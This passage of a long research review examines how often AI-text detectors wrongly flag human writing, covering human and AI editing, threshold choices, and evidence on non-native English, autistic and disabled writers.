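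| GLTR | Token statistics | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Zero-shot | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+ | Zero-shot | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| BiScope | Zero-shot | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| DiVeye | Zero-shot | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| DetectLLM-LRR | Zero-shot | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Binoculars | Zero-shot | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| RoBERTa | Trained classifier | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| RADAR | Trained classifier | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| MAGE | Trained classifier | 16.7% | 7.6% |

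At these settings, hiring an editor would raise a writer's risk of a false accusation if their university used Fast-DetectGPT, but cut it by more than half if the university used MAGE. The paper's appendix gives somewhat different rates for the same years, with MAGE's falling from 21.9% to 8.9%, but the two detectors' rates still move in opposite directions.

Park and colleagues suggest that editing makes wording more predictable, which would raise the scores of detectors based on token statistics. Those scores did rise slightly, though the evidence is only a correlation. It is less clear why MAGE scores polished prose as more human. After ChatGPT's release, MAGE flagged only 10.1% of the originals, less than half its earlier rate, which is given in the appendix. If more customers were using AI by then, a good detector should have flagged more of the originals.

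The extreme rates at the top of the table need more explanation, because they say more about the threshold than about the detectors. The 13 tools produce different kinds of number, so the team converted each to a scale from 0 to 1 and counted anything above 0.5 as AI. They did not calibrate the threshold for each tool. For log-likelihood, they used this conversion, where L is the average logarithm from the perplexity formula:

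score = 1 / (1 + exp(−2 × (L + 5)))

The score exceeds 0.5 whenever L is above −5, meaning a perplexity below about 148. "Before the toast burns", with its perplexity of 37.6, would score 94%. The customers' manuscripts averaged 98%, although people had written them. With a better threshold, log-likelihood might have flagged far fewer human texts, so 99.8% is not a fair error rate for a properly configured tool. RoBERTa's 93.1% probably has a different cause, since this version was built to recognise GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

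The threshold affects how much the false positive rate changes after editing, but not how much the score changes. Log-rank, for example, flagged every original at the threshold used, so its false positive rate could not rise. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the rates depend on the threshold, but write that the changes after editing do not, which is true only of the score.

Heavier editing usually produced larger shifts. MAGE's average score fell by 0.032 in the least edited fifth of documents and by 0.214 in the most edited fifth. But the shifts varied widely between documents, and the amount of editing explained at most about 4% of that variation for any detector, so it would be unsafe to tell a particular student that a proofreader had caused their high score.

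The study also included no AI-written texts, so it can't show how many of them each tool would have caught at these settings, or whether editing such texts would change their scores in the same way. It didn't test commercial detectors, which schools are most likely to buy. One of the three authors, Jeong, works for Wordvice, which has a commercial interest in how detectors treat edited writing.

### When AI does the polishing

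Many students now edit their writing with a chatbot or a grammar tool. Saha and Feizi (2025), in *Almost AI, Almost Human*, had five language models polish 300 human texts, including blog posts, emails, news stories and talks. Some requests specified a degree of polishing, from "extremely minor" to "major", and others specified a share of the words to change, from 1% to 75%. They discarded versions whose meaning had changed too much and ran the remaining texts, about 14,700, through 12 detectors.

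GLTR flagged 6.8% of the untouched texts, but 40.9% of those with extremely minor polishing by GPT-4o. Several detectors flagged lightly and heavily polished texts at similar rates. A large RoBERTa model flagged 47.7% of texts with minor polishing and 52.0% of those with major polishing. Fast-DetectGPT flagged slightly more texts when the chatbot was asked to change 1% of the words than when it was asked to change 75%. The rates also depended on which chatbot did the polishing. On average, detectors flagged 45% of texts with extremely minor polishing by Llama 2, an older model, compared with 25% to 32% for the newer ones.

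When Llama 2 was asked to give texts extremely minor polishing, GPTZero flagged 64.7% of the results and Pangram flagged 42.6%. These rates depend on the low thresholds Saha and Feizi used, 0.03 for GPTZero and 0.01 for Pangram, which they chose because they gave the best accuracy on wholly human and wholly AI texts. Llama 2 also often failed to keep its edits minor, and the researchers discarded about a third of them for changing the text too much.

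Newer studies have produced very different figures for the same two products. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii et al., 2026) tested them on abstracts from published papers. Neither product flagged any of the 306 originals from 2013 to 2015. The researchers then asked Gemini 3 Flash to improve the prose of each abstract and make it sound more human. They call this light editing, but the instructions asked for a rewrite, not just grammar corrections.

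Saha and colleagues defined polishing more strictly. Some conferences let reviewers use AI to improve the language of a review but not to write its content, so they told five models to improve grammar, flow and clarity while preserving the content. They also dropped any polished review that was more than a quarter longer than the original.

| Study | What the AI did | What counted as a flag | Pangram | GPTZero |
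|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and Feizi | "Extremely minor" polishing by Llama 2 | Score above 0.01 (Pangram) or 0.03 (GPTZero) | 42.6% | 64.7% |
| Karr and colleagues | Rewriting of 2013–15 abstracts to improve the prose | Score of 0.5 or more | 64.4% | 37.6% |
| Saha and colleagues | Polishing with instructions to preserve content | The label "AI", not "mixed" | 3.1% | 3.4% |

The software versions and types of text also differed, so the table doesn't show which difference caused the rates to vary, but the lowest rates come from the study with the strictest instructions and the most cautious definition of a flag. For a teacher whose rules permit polishing, 3% is the most relevant figure, and it is not negligible. NeurIPS received more than 75,000 reviews in 2025. If every reviewer had used AI only to polish, a 3% rate would have meant over 2,000 wrongful accusations.

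The score also depends on the kind of help a writer gets. Saha and colleagues accepted every suggestion that the writing assistant Grammarly made for 100 human reviews, and Pangram called 89 of the results human, 11 mixed and none AI. But when they used one machine translator to turn English reviews into German, Chinese or Japanese and another to turn them back into English, Pangram labelled at least 1% of the results AI for every combination. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) points out that the model card for a newer version of Pangram lists AI translations as outside what the tool is meant to judge. A school that uses the score against a student who drafted in another language is ignoring that warning.

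Students may also get more help than they asked for. When Saha and colleagues attached the paper under review, or left out the instruction to preserve content, the models sometimes added criticisms that the reviewer had never made. Pangram labelled these reviews as AI much more often, around 20% of the time. The detector is then picking up a real change in content, even though the writer only meant to tidy the English.

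### Did AI touch the text, and did the writer break a rule?

Saha and Feizi count a flag on lightly polished text as a false positive, although an AI had worked on every one of those texts. Pangram flagged 42.6% of them and, at the same threshold, none of the 300 originals. If the question is whether AI touched the text, Pangram was right about the texts it flagged and wrong about the 57.4% it missed. But all the flags were wrong if the question is whether the writer broke a rule against generating essays. A single score isn't enough to answer both questions, and a university that bans AI altogether needs a different threshold from one that allows proofreading.

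*EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) shows how far apart the thresholds can be. The researchers, several of whom work for Pangram Labs, trained a network to estimate how much an AI had changed a human text, using only the edited version. Pangram has built the method into its product. Its older detector gave Saha and Feizi's polished texts scores close to 0 or 1, while EditLens scores rose with the amount of polishing. On one version of EditLens, the best threshold was 0.039 for separating purely human texts from everything else, and 0.960 for separating fully generated texts from everything else. An essay that scored 0.5 would therefore break the rules of a course that bans any AI editing, but not those of a course that bans only fully generated text.

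Pangram labelled 74.7% of Saha and colleagues' AI-polished reviews human, while GPTZero labelled only 10.5% human. Under a ban on all AI use, Pangram would therefore miss most violations of this kind, and GPTZero would catch most of them. But if a university allows AI for polishing only and counts a "mixed" label as an offence, GPTZero's greater sensitivity would do harm by flagging permitted work.

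Measuring the amount of editing more precisely has limited benefits. *MixDetect* (2026) estimates which words an AI edited and how heavily, which would at least give a student and a panel particular sentences to discuss. *Beyond the Final Actor* (2026) tries to distinguish a text's creator from its editor. Shan and colleagues found that AI editing left different traces from AI generation in their data, which is some reason for optimism, but their measures were much worse at telling edited text from purely human text.

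Even a detector that could perfectly identify who wrote a text's words would not show who supplied its ideas. Saha and colleagues gave a model a human reviewer's main points and had it write them up at about four times the length. Pangram labelled 92.6% of the results AI, although the judgements were the reviewer's. *IdeaLens* (2026) treats the source of a document's ideas and the source of its prose as separate things to detect. Pangram 4 identified 97.3% of documents in which a model had supplied both, but it averaged only 50.5% accuracy on the other three combinations of human and machine sources.

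Students who want to deceive can exploit the same gap. Karr and colleagues ran their AI-written abstracts through Undetectable AI, a "humaniser" that rewrites text to evade detectors, and fewer than 4% still scored 0.5 or more. Saha and colleagues used the same service on generated reviews, but Pangram still labelled 92.8% of them AI or mixed. An honest reviewer who humanised a merely polished review to avoid a false accusation would have made one more likely. GPTZero's rate of "AI" labels on such reviews rose from 3.0% to 65.6% after humanising.

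A student can also break the rules without submitting any machine-written prose. In a course that forbids using AI for planning, a student might take an entire argument from a chatbot and write it up unaided. A detector that examines only the wording should then classify the essay as human-written, since the student did write the prose.

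## Are non-native English writers wrongly flagged more often?

A detector with an overall false positive rate of 1% could still wrongly flag one in ten second-language writers, if they make up a tenth of the test sample and nobody else is wrongly flagged. The overall rate therefore can't show whether a detector is fair to second-language writers. To test that, researchers have to calculate the rate separately for each group, using texts that are certain to be human-written, which usually means texts from before ChatGPT.

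### Seven detectors in March 2023

The dispute started with *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023). The researchers, all at Stanford University, took 91 essays from a Chinese education forum, written in 2020 or earlier for the TOEFL, a standard test of English for non-native speakers. They compared these with 88 essays by American eighth-graders, aged about 13 or 14, from a public collection that the Hewlett Foundation had sponsored for research on automated marking. They ran both sets through seven detectors available online on 15 March 2023: Originality.AI, Sapling, Crossplag, GPTZero, ZeroGPT, and tools from OpenAI and Quill.org.

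On average, the detectors flagged 61.2% of the TOEFL essays and 5.2% of the American ones. All seven detectors flagged 18 of the 91 TOEFL essays, and at least one flagged 89. Two US government agencies and two charitable funders supported the senior researcher, James Zou, and the team declared no conflict of interest.

All seven detectors wrongly flagged the same 18 essays. If their mistakes had been independent, they would have agreed on about three at most. They agreed on more because they all misclassified the same kind of essay, one with significantly lower perplexity (more predictable wording) than the others. A teacher who checked a suspicious result with a second detector of similar design would mostly have got the same error again.

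### What happened when ChatGPT changed the words

To test whether vocabulary was the cause, Liang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to improve the word choices in the TOEFL essays to sound more like a native speaker's. The average flag rate fell from 61.2% to 11.8%, and only one essay was still flagged by all seven detectors. They then asked ChatGPT to simplify the word choices in the American essays, as if a non-native speaker had written them, and the rate rose from 5.2% to 56.7%. Perplexity went up in the first test and down in the second.

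These tests are stronger evidence than the original comparison because they compare versions of the same essay, with the same topic and original author. ChatGPT rewrote both sets, so traces of its writing alone can't explain why flags fell in one set and rose in the other. But it may have changed grammar and sentence structure along with the vocabulary, so the tests don't completely isolate the effect of word choice.

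Emi (2025), in *How accurate is Pangram AI Detection on ESL?*, disputes what the 11.8% means, objecting that the Stanford team still counted the essays as human after a chatbot had edited them. Emi works for Pangram Labs, which sells a rival detector, but the objection is reasonable. If the question is whether AI touched the text, the detectors missed nearly nine in ten of the edited essays. They also flagged people's own writing far more often than the same writing after ChatGPT had edited it, so a student could have lowered the risk of being flagged by using the software that the rules were meant to keep out.

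The team also looked for the pattern in professional writing by measuring perplexity in the abstracts of 1,574 papers accepted for ICLR 2023, a machine learning conference. The submission deadline fell two months before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts by authors based in countries where English is not the native language were more predictable on average (p = 0.035), and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for reviewers' ratings. This supports the explanation, but comparing perplexity does not give false positive rates for academic papers.

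### Limits of the comparison

The samples are small, so the 61% is imprecise, but a gap of 56 percentage points is much too large to be due to chance. The more serious problem is that the two groups differed in far more than language. The non-native writers were preparing for an English exam, and essays for such exams often follow a taught template. They were also probably older than the American schoolchildren. Their essays all came from one Chinese forum, so the result is weak evidence about people whose first language is Spanish or Arabic. The American essays had been public since 2012, and a developer could have trained a detector on them, which would make the 5.2% artificially low.

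The 91 TOEFL essays were also all under 150 words, as Adamson points out in *Turnitin's AI detector shows no statistically significant bias against English Language Learners*. Texts that short give a detector less evidence, and most coursework is much longer.

Liang and colleagues acknowledged that their samples were small and that most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, already an old model. They called for larger tests with newer models. They also strongly advised against using detectors in education, particularly on work by non-native speakers, which was sound advice for the tools available that month.

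### Tests by companies and an exam organisation

Turnitin's detector was not among the seven, and the company responded in 2023 with its own test. Adamson, a Turnitin scientist, used two collections of writing by learners of English and the same collection of American school essays that the Stanford team had used. Adamson divided the texts into four groups by first language and length, with up to 2,000 texts in each. Among texts of at least 300 words, both language groups had false positive rates slightly above the company's 1% target, with no significant difference between them. Emi gives the rates as 1.4% for second-language writers and 1.3% for native speakers.

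If each group contained the full 2,000 texts, those rates come to about 28 and 26 false flags. With counts that small, the true rate for second-language writers could be up to about 0.8 percentage points higher than the rate for native speakers, or 0.6 points lower. So the test rules out anything like the 2023 gap but could have missed a modest one. If the true difference were 0.8 points, a university that checked 10,000 essays by second-language writers would wrongly flag 80 more than it would at the native speakers' rate.

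For texts of 150 to 300 words, Turnitin found a larger gap between the groups, and false positives exceeded the target. The company had already set a 300-word minimum after finding too many errors on short submissions, so its customers should not see scores for texts this short. Turnitin also acknowledges that most of the second-language texts were short persuasive or informative tasks, because it had no comparable public collection of full-length university work. Its evidence is therefore weakest for the essays and dissertations that universities mark.

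In 2024, Jiang and colleagues at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE graduate admissions test, trained their own models to recognise GRE essays written by ChatGPT. The models identified AI essays with close to 100% accuracy. The team then compared the results for native and non-native speakers and found no bias. According to Emi, the comparison used about 2,000 essays by non-native speakers.

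The ETS detectors used perplexity as one of their features, so perplexity can disadvantage learners when used alone but need not do so in a detector trained on plenty of learners' writing. Unlike a university, ETS has everyone answer a fixed set of questions within a fixed time, and it holds a large stock of genuine answers to train on. It also has an interest in showing that it can police its own exam fairly. Its study shows that someone can build a detector without the gap, but doesn't show that the products on sale are free of it.

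Emi's test of Pangram is the largest on second-language writing, with 25,021 texts from four collections. Pangram flagged eight of them (0.032%) and none of the 91 TOEFL essays. In the collections Turnitin had used, it flagged 0.02% of second-language texts of at least 300 words and none of the native speakers' texts. Emi attributes these low rates to Pangram's training. The company includes English from foreign websites in its training data, asks language models to imitate non-native writers, and repeatedly searches for human texts that resemble AI output and trains on those too.

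Pangram ran this test on its own product, though Emi says the company kept all four collections out of the training data. Pangram flagged none of the 91 TOEFL essays, but that result adds little by itself, since a detector that wrongly flags 1% of such essays on average would still have about a 40% chance of flagging none. Emi reports that GPTZero's own figure for those essays is 1.1%, or one essay, with another 6.6% labelled as possible AI content. That is a huge improvement on the rates of March 2023, but the essays have been public since then, so developers have had time to improve their scores on them specifically.

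### Tests by university researchers

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three commercial detectors and an open one on 1,992 human passages from before 2020. With the threshold at 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the passages, Originality.ai flagged 0.1% and GPTZero flagged 0.7%. The open detector, an old RoBERTa model, flagged 95%. Both researchers work at the University of Chicago and declared no conflicts of interest. Two university centres and a Google research programme funded the work.

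People often cite this study as an answer to Liang and colleagues, but it did not divide the writers by first language. Half the passages came from English novels, and the rest were news articles, blogs, reviews and résumés. If second-language writers had written a tenth of the passages and received all of GPTZero's false positives, their false positive rate would have been about 7%. The results do show how much better the commercial tools had become. They also confirm that length matters, since the false positive rate reached 2.5% for Pangram and 3.3% for GPTZero on restaurant reviews under 50 words.

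The study also suggests why the gap may have shrunk. Jabarian and Imas had four language models write counterparts of similar length to the human passages, and measured how varied the vocabulary was in each. In all six genres, all four models used a more varied vocabulary than the human writers. A detector trained on such texts would be unlikely to treat a limited vocabulary as a sign of AI, and might even treat it as a sign of human writing. This is an inference, since the researchers tested no learners' essays, but it fits the low rates at which newer detectors wrongly flag those essays.

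The risk may have moved to learners who use more academic vocabulary. Karr and colleagues found that Pangram and GPTZero gave higher AI scores to recent scientific abstracts with more long words and more words from a standard academic vocabulary list. Their analysis mixed original abstracts with AI rewrites, so the correlation may only reflect how AI writes. If it also holds for unaided writing, students who have memorised words like "furthermore" and "significant" are at greater risk than those who write plainly. Non-native writers range from beginners to professors, and *Who Writes What* (2025) suggests that detectors might misjudge weaker writers for their unidiomatic phrases and advanced ones for their polish.

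*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* comes closest among 2026 studies to an independent test by first language. Three researchers at Harvard and New York University analysed applications to an American master's programme in public policy, each with at least five essays of roughly 250 to 500 words. GPTZero gave them free access to its detector. Among people who applied before ChatGPT's release, GPTZero wrongly flagged at least one essay for 0.8%, and Pangram for 0.3%. The researchers found no evidence of a higher false positive rate for international applicants or for people who had taken an English test such as the TOEFL.

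This result rests on a small number of false flags. Even if all 7,462 applicants had applied before ChatGPT, a rate of 0.8% would mean only about 60 people, and half the application years came later. But having so few false flags also limits how large a gap between groups could be. About half the applicants came from universities abroad. If their share was similar in the early years and they had received every false flag, their rate would still have been only about 1.6% for GPTZero and 0.6% for Pangram. For the roughly one-fifth of applicants who submitted English test scores, the maximum rates are about 4% and 1.4%. These people were applying to a competitive programme, so their English was probably better than that of many students who have just started a degree abroad.

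Pratama (2025), in *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools*, tested detectors on 72 abstracts from nine scholarly journals, all published by 2021. Half came from authors at institutions in five English-speaking countries, and half from authors in countries where English is neither official nor widely spoken. GPTZero flagged none of the 72. ZeroGPT flagged seven abstracts by native authors and five by non-native authors, while DetectGPT flagged ten and thirteen. ZeroGPT and DetectGPT performed badly for both groups, but the differences between groups were only two or three abstracts out of 36, which could easily be due to chance, and they went in opposite directions.

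Pratama used the country of an author's institution as a stand-in for first language, as Liang and colleagues did with the conference papers. Du and Koga (2025), in *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection*, criticise another study for doing the same, because many researchers at American institutions grew up or trained elsewhere. Misclassifying writers this way tends to make a real difference look smaller, so Pratama's results may understate any gap. Park and colleagues' before-and-after design avoids this problem, but it can't show how native speakers would have fared.

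In a July 2026 case study, *False Positive Risk in AI Detection of L2 Academic Writing*, Za'rour and Altakhaineh examined academic manuscripts by one second-language author whose work detectors had repeatedly flagged. They looked for five features that make a text predictable, including formulaic phrases and unvaried vocabulary, and built two simple simulations of a detector. One simulation flagged 62% of the manuscripts and the other 38%.

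The 62% measures something different from the Stanford result, so it does not confirm that result. Za'rour and Altakhaineh chose the author because of the earlier flags, had no native speakers for comparison, and say that their simulations do not establish how commercial detectors behave. Their study usefully describes how one person's honest prose can have several of the supposed signs of AI at once, but it can't show how common such people are.

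### When students use AI to fix their English

Even if detectors have equal false positive rates on unaided writing, they may flag second-language writers more often, because these writers have more reason to use AI for help with their English. Pratama asked two chatbots to improve the clarity and readability of the same 72 abstracts. GPTZero then gave the non-native authors' versions an average score of 44.6% and the native authors' versions 30.7%. It scored 25% of the non-native versions as entirely AI-written and 11% of the native ones. The other two detectors' average scores did not differ significantly between the two groups.

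Pratama calls this a bias in GPTZero. But the chatbots may have changed the non-native authors' abstracts more, in which case an accurate detector should have given those abstracts higher scores. The evidence is also weak. The p-value was 0.036 for one detector out of three, and the test counted every abstract twice, once for each chatbot. Whatever the cause, a non-native author who used a chatbot only to tidy an abstract would have been more likely to score 100% than a native author who did the same.

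The admissions study found a much larger difference in real applications. In 2025, GPTZero flagged at least one essay as AI-written for 69.3% of international applicants and 38.6% of domestic ones. False positives probably don't explain this, because GPTZero flagged almost nobody in either group who applied before ChatGPT's release. The programme banned AI, so most of the flagged applicants had probably broken its rules. On a course that allows AI for language help, though, the same use of AI could put many more international students under suspicion for permitted work.

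Teachers can also create a gap by checking some students more than others. Emi warns that a teacher who suspects second-language students of being less honest may check their essays more often. If a teacher checks every essay by an international student and only a few of the others, international students will receive most of the false flags, even if the detector wrongly flags both groups at the same rate.

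### Which detectors still show a gap

The false positive rates below are for writing that people produced without AI.

| Study | Detector | Texts | Length | Second-language or non-native writers | Native writers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, 2023 | Average of seven | 91 TOEFL essays, 88 US school essays | TOEFL essays under 150 words | 61.2% | 5.2% |
| Adamson, 2023 | Turnitin | Up to 2,000 per group | 300 words or more | 1.4% | 1.3% |
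| Adamson, 2023 | Turnitin without its minimum length | Up to 2,000 per group | 150–300 words | Larger gap than at 300 words or more | – |
| Jiang and colleagues, 2024 | ETS's own models | GRE essays, about 2,000 by non-native speakers | Timed exam essays | No bias found | – |
| Emi, 2025 | Pangram | Same collections as Turnitin | 300 words or more | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| Pratama, 2025 | GPTZero | 36 per group | Journal abstracts | 0.0% | 0.0% |
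| Pratama, 2025 | ZeroGPT | 36 per group | Journal abstracts | 13.9% | 19.4% |
| Pratama, 2025 | DetectGPT | 36 per group | Journal abstracts | 36.1% | 27.8% |
| Jabarian and Imas, 2025 | GPTZero, Originality.ai, Pangram | 1,992 passages in six genres | Genre averages from 80 to 967 words | Not separated: 0.7%, 0.1% and 0.0% overall | – |
| *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, 2026 | GPTZero 3.9 | Applications from before ChatGPT | 250–500 words per essay | No higher rate found: 0.8% of all applicants | – |
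| *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, 2026 | Pangram 3.1 | Applications from before ChatGPT | 250–500 words per essay | Not separated: 0.3% of all applicants | – |

Only two of these results show a clear gap on unaided writing: the average for the seven detectors from March 2023, and Turnitin's result on texts shorter than it now accepts. For recent versions of GPTZero and Pangram, the evidence suggests a small gap or none, and some of that evidence comes from researchers outside the companies. Turnitin's claim for longer texts is plausible but rests on the company's own 2023 test. Originality.ai has a low overall rate of false flags, with no breakdown by language. DetectGPT's difference is too uncertain to interpret, and neither DetectGPT nor ZeroGPT is accurate enough to use on anyone.

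The 61% figure is an average over seven tools as they stood on one day, tested on very short essays from one forum, so it should not be quoted as today's rate. Two of those tools have since produced very different results on Pratama's abstracts by non-native writers, of which GPTZero flagged none and ZeroGPT flagged 14%. Because the texts were different, the change doesn't measure how much the tools improved, but it shows that the old average is a poor guide to how a particular detector will classify a particular essay.

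People still use it that way. In August 2026, *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, 2026) opened an argument about current university policy with the 61% figure and called international students "the group these tools misread most", though it acknowledged that error rates vary by tool and sample. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (Liang, 2026), a doctoral dissertation from the same month, includes the 2023 study as a chapter, so its later date does not reflect new measurements.

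Reviews can also make old results look current. *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, a systematic review, gives median false positive rates of 55.7% for non-native students and 3.2% for native speakers across six experiments. It concludes that a non-native student is about 17 times as likely to face a false accusation. But the recent tests of GPTZero and Pangram found nothing close to those rates, so the medians describe the detectors in those six experiments and can't be applied to whichever detector a university has bought.

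The most dramatic figure in circulation, nearly 98%, is the share of TOEFL essays flagged by at least one of the seven detectors. Mikros misreports it as the rate for a single detector. The combined risk applies to a student whose teacher tries one tool after another until one flags the essay, but not to a student whose university runs only one detector.

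## Are disabled and neurodivergent writers wrongly flagged more often?

The evidence on disabled and neurodivergent writers is much thinner than the evidence on second-language writers. (Neurodivergent people have conditions such as autism, ADHD or dyslexia, which affect how they think or learn.) Only one study seems to have compared a detector's results for neurodivergent people and others, and it used Reddit posts, not coursework. The other evidence is mostly personal accounts, and surveys that count accusations without establishing which were false.

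### Posts from autism forums

Chambers and Kelley (2025), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, tested whether detectors are more likely to mistake autistic people's writing for a machine's. They collected posts dated from 2010 to 2024 from 13 Reddit forums about autism and 12 popular general forums where people also write long first-person posts, for example about mental health or embarrassing moments.

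The researchers kept one post per user and dropped posts under 1,000 characters (roughly 200 words). From the general group, they removed posts that mentioned autism and posts by anyone who also appeared in the autism group. From the autism group, they removed posts that mentioned autism alongside phrases such as "my daughter", because relatives had written some of the posts in the autism forums. They then ran the remaining posts through a free detector that OpenAI released in 2019 to recognise text from its GPT-2 model.

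The posts in the general forums were much longer on average, and the detector flagged short posts more often. So the researchers ran a second test using only posts longer than 300 words, each cut to 300.

| | Full posts | Posts cut to 300 words |
|---|---|---|
| Number of posts | 59,947 | 33,216 |
| Flagged, autism forums | 1.9% | 1.7% |
| Flagged, general forums | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Difference | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
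| Odds ratio | 1.25 | 1.50 |

The gap remained in the second test, so length doesn't explain it. In both tests it was too large to put down to chance.

The odds ratio of 1.50 and the difference of half a percentage point describe the same result. Of every 1,000 shortened posts from each group, the detector flagged about 17 from the autism forums and 12 from the general ones. The odds of a flag, meaning flagged posts divided by unflagged ones, were therefore 17 to 983 and 12 to 988, a ratio of about 1.42. Chambers and Kelley's figure of 1.50 is slightly higher partly because they adjusted for other differences between the posts, such as date and sentence length. Readers who see only the 50% increase in odds may think that detectors flag a large share of autistic writers, while those who see only the half-point difference may not realise that autistic people would still be overrepresented among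 the wrongly accused.

### What the Reddit study leaves open

Chambers and Kelley didn't know which writers were autistic. Some people in the autism forums are not autistic, and some in the general forums are, with or without a diagnosis. The researchers argue that this blurs the comparison, so the true gap may be larger than the one they measured. That would be right if mislabelling were the only problem, but they also didn't match the posts by topic. People asking about a diagnosis use different words from people describing a bad date, which can create a gap even though mislabelling tends to hide one. The study can't show which of the two had more effect.

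The flagged posts may also include a few that AI wrote, but this is probably a minor problem, since a detector built for GPT-2 is likely to miss most text from newer chatbots. Using only posts from before 2020 would have avoided the problem, but the older archive covered far fewer of the autism forums, so the researchers adjusted for date instead.

The age of the detector matters more. A detector built to recognise GPT-2 flagged 93% of the human manuscripts that Park and colleagues tested, compared with under 2% of these Reddit posts. Error rates vary so much between kinds of writing that we can't assume the half-point gap holds for student essays or current commercial detectors. The old model may still be in use, though. Chambers and Kelley briefly tried another free detector and got the same scores to two decimal places, which suggests that some websites run OpenAI's model under their own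 name.

The study also gives little support to the usual explanation that autistic people write unusually predictable and regular prose. Perplexity and burstiness (here, variation in sentence length) were about the same in both groups, and if anything slightly higher in the autism forums. In the first test, the detector was less likely to flag posts with higher perplexity, which should have helped the autistic writers a little. In the second, neither measure had a detectable effect. Chambers and Kelley note that researchers have described autistic language both as repetitive and clichéd and as full of invented words and odd phrases. These two tendencies might cancel out in an average, but that would not explain the gap.

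### Personal accounts and Bloomberg's test

Other evidence comes from people who believe a detector misjudged them. Chambers and Kelley describe a 2024 book chapter by Gegg-Harrison and Quarterman, who ran a small collection of their own writing through several popular detectors. They found much higher false positive rates than the companies advertised, and suggested that their own neurodivergence might be one reason. Neurodivergent students and writers had also contacted them with similar suspicions. But testing only their own writing can't separate the effect of neurodivergence from that of academic style, or of anything else the two have in common.

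Some later sources have stated the claim more firmly than its evidence supports. Northern Illinois University's teaching centre, which lists the chapter as a resource, says that neurodiverse students are "more likely to be falsely flagged" but gives no rate. Oldham (2026) quotes that sentence in *Disability, assistive technology and integrity double standards* as the finding of "a detailed critical review". *A sociolinguistic approach to AI detectors* cites the same chapter but more accurately calls the evidence anecdotal.

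Davalos and Yin (2024) report in *AI Detectors Falsely Accuse Students of Cheating*, a Bloomberg Businessweek investigation, that Moira Olmsted, a trainee teacher at Central Methodist University, received a zero for a reading summary in 2023 after a detector flagged it. She told the university that she is autistic and writes in a formulaic way that software might mistake for AI. The university changed the grade, but her instructor warned her that another flag would be treated like plagiarism. Olmsted began recording her screen while she worked and changing her vocabulary and syntax. Her explanation is plausible, but one case can't show whether autism caused the flag, because detectors also flag people who aren't autistic.

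Davalos and Yin also tested GPTZero and Copyleaks on 500 randomly chosen application essays that Texas A&M University had received in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT was released. They obtained the essays through a public records request, so developers could not have trained their detectors on them. The detectors wrongly flagged 1% to 2%, sometimes with almost complete certainty. People often cite this test in discussions of neurodivergent students, but it did not record which applicants were disabled. Even if it had, five to ten wrong flags would be too few for a useful comparison. Their article names neurodivergent students among those most at risk, but bases this on the views of students, academics and developers.

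### AI use, accusations and false accusations

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US civil rights group, regularly surveys schools about AI. It reports some results separately for students with an Individualized Education Program (IEP) or a 504 plan, the two documents that set out a disabled student's support in American schools. These plans cover many kinds of disability, so the results don't show how dyslexic or autistic students fare.

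The figures below come from CDT's *Survey Research on Parent, Student, and Teacher Experiences* (2023), CDT's *Out of Step* (2025), which reports a survey from summer 2024, and *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025).

| What CDT asked about | Survey | Students with a plan | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has ever used generative AI | 2023 | 72% | 58% of all students |
| Has conversations with AI at least once a week | 2025 | 50% | 30% of students without a plan |
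| Child got in trouble for using AI on schoolwork, or being accused of it (parents' answers) | 2023 | 31% | 18% of children without a plan |
| Student or someone they know got in trouble for the same reasons | 2024 | 59% | 53% of all students |

None of these figures measures how often students are falsely accused. The first two rows cover AI use, most of which may be allowed or unrelated to school. The last two combine students who cheated with students who did not. The last row also includes acquaintances, so many students could be reporting the same well-known case.

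A detector can flag one group much more often than another without wrongly flagging it more often. Suppose a school checks 1,000 essays by students with disability plans and 1,000 by other students. Its detector catches 90% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. If AI wrote 200 essays in the first group and 100 in the second, the detector will flag 188 essays in the first group and 99 in the second. Eight of the flags in the first group will be wrong, compared with nine in the second.

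CDT came closest to measuring false accusations in 2024. According to the education news site K-12 Dive, one in five students said that they or someone they knew had faced an accusation that nobody could prove or that turned out to be wrong. CDT did not publish this figure separately for students with plans. The figure also includes accusations against students who did cheat but whose teachers couldn't prove it.

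Disabled students may not use AI more than other students everywhere. For *How is GenAI used by Dyslexic, Neurodivergent and Disabled students*, Fletcher, Chen and colleagues (2024) surveyed students at Nottingham Trent University in England. Of these students, 45% used generative AI for their studies at least a few times a month and 31% never did, which was similar to the results of a general UK student survey.

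Disabled students may also receive more false flags because teachers check their work more often, the same risk that Emi raised for second-language students. Dwyer and Laird (2024), in *Up in the Air*, surveyed 460 American teachers in late 2023 and found that 76% of licensed special education teachers regularly used a detector, compared with 62% of other teachers. The exact figures deserve some caution, because 68% of all teachers in that survey regularly used a detector, but only 39% did in CDT's survey the following summer. Special education teachers still had a higher rate in the later survey, at 48%. Neither survey counted false flags among these teachers' students.

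### How a disability might lead to a flag

Researchers have tested few of the possible explanations, and apparently none on students with a confirmed diagnosis.

| Possible cause | Whom it might affect | What tests have found |
|---|---|---|
| Formal or formulaic phrasing | Autistic writers | A small gap on Reddit posts, which predictability did not explain |
| Uneven performance | Writers with ADHD or dyslexia, among others | Not tested |
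| Word prediction and dictation | Writers with dyslexia or a physical disability | Not tested |
| Spelling and grammar correction | Writers with dyslexia | Little effect in tests on general writing |
| Automatic rewriting | Anyone who uses it | Large effect in tests on general writing |
| Heavy revision | Writers with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) | Tested only with professional editors, with mixed results |
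| Learning English after a sign language | Deaf writers | Not tested |
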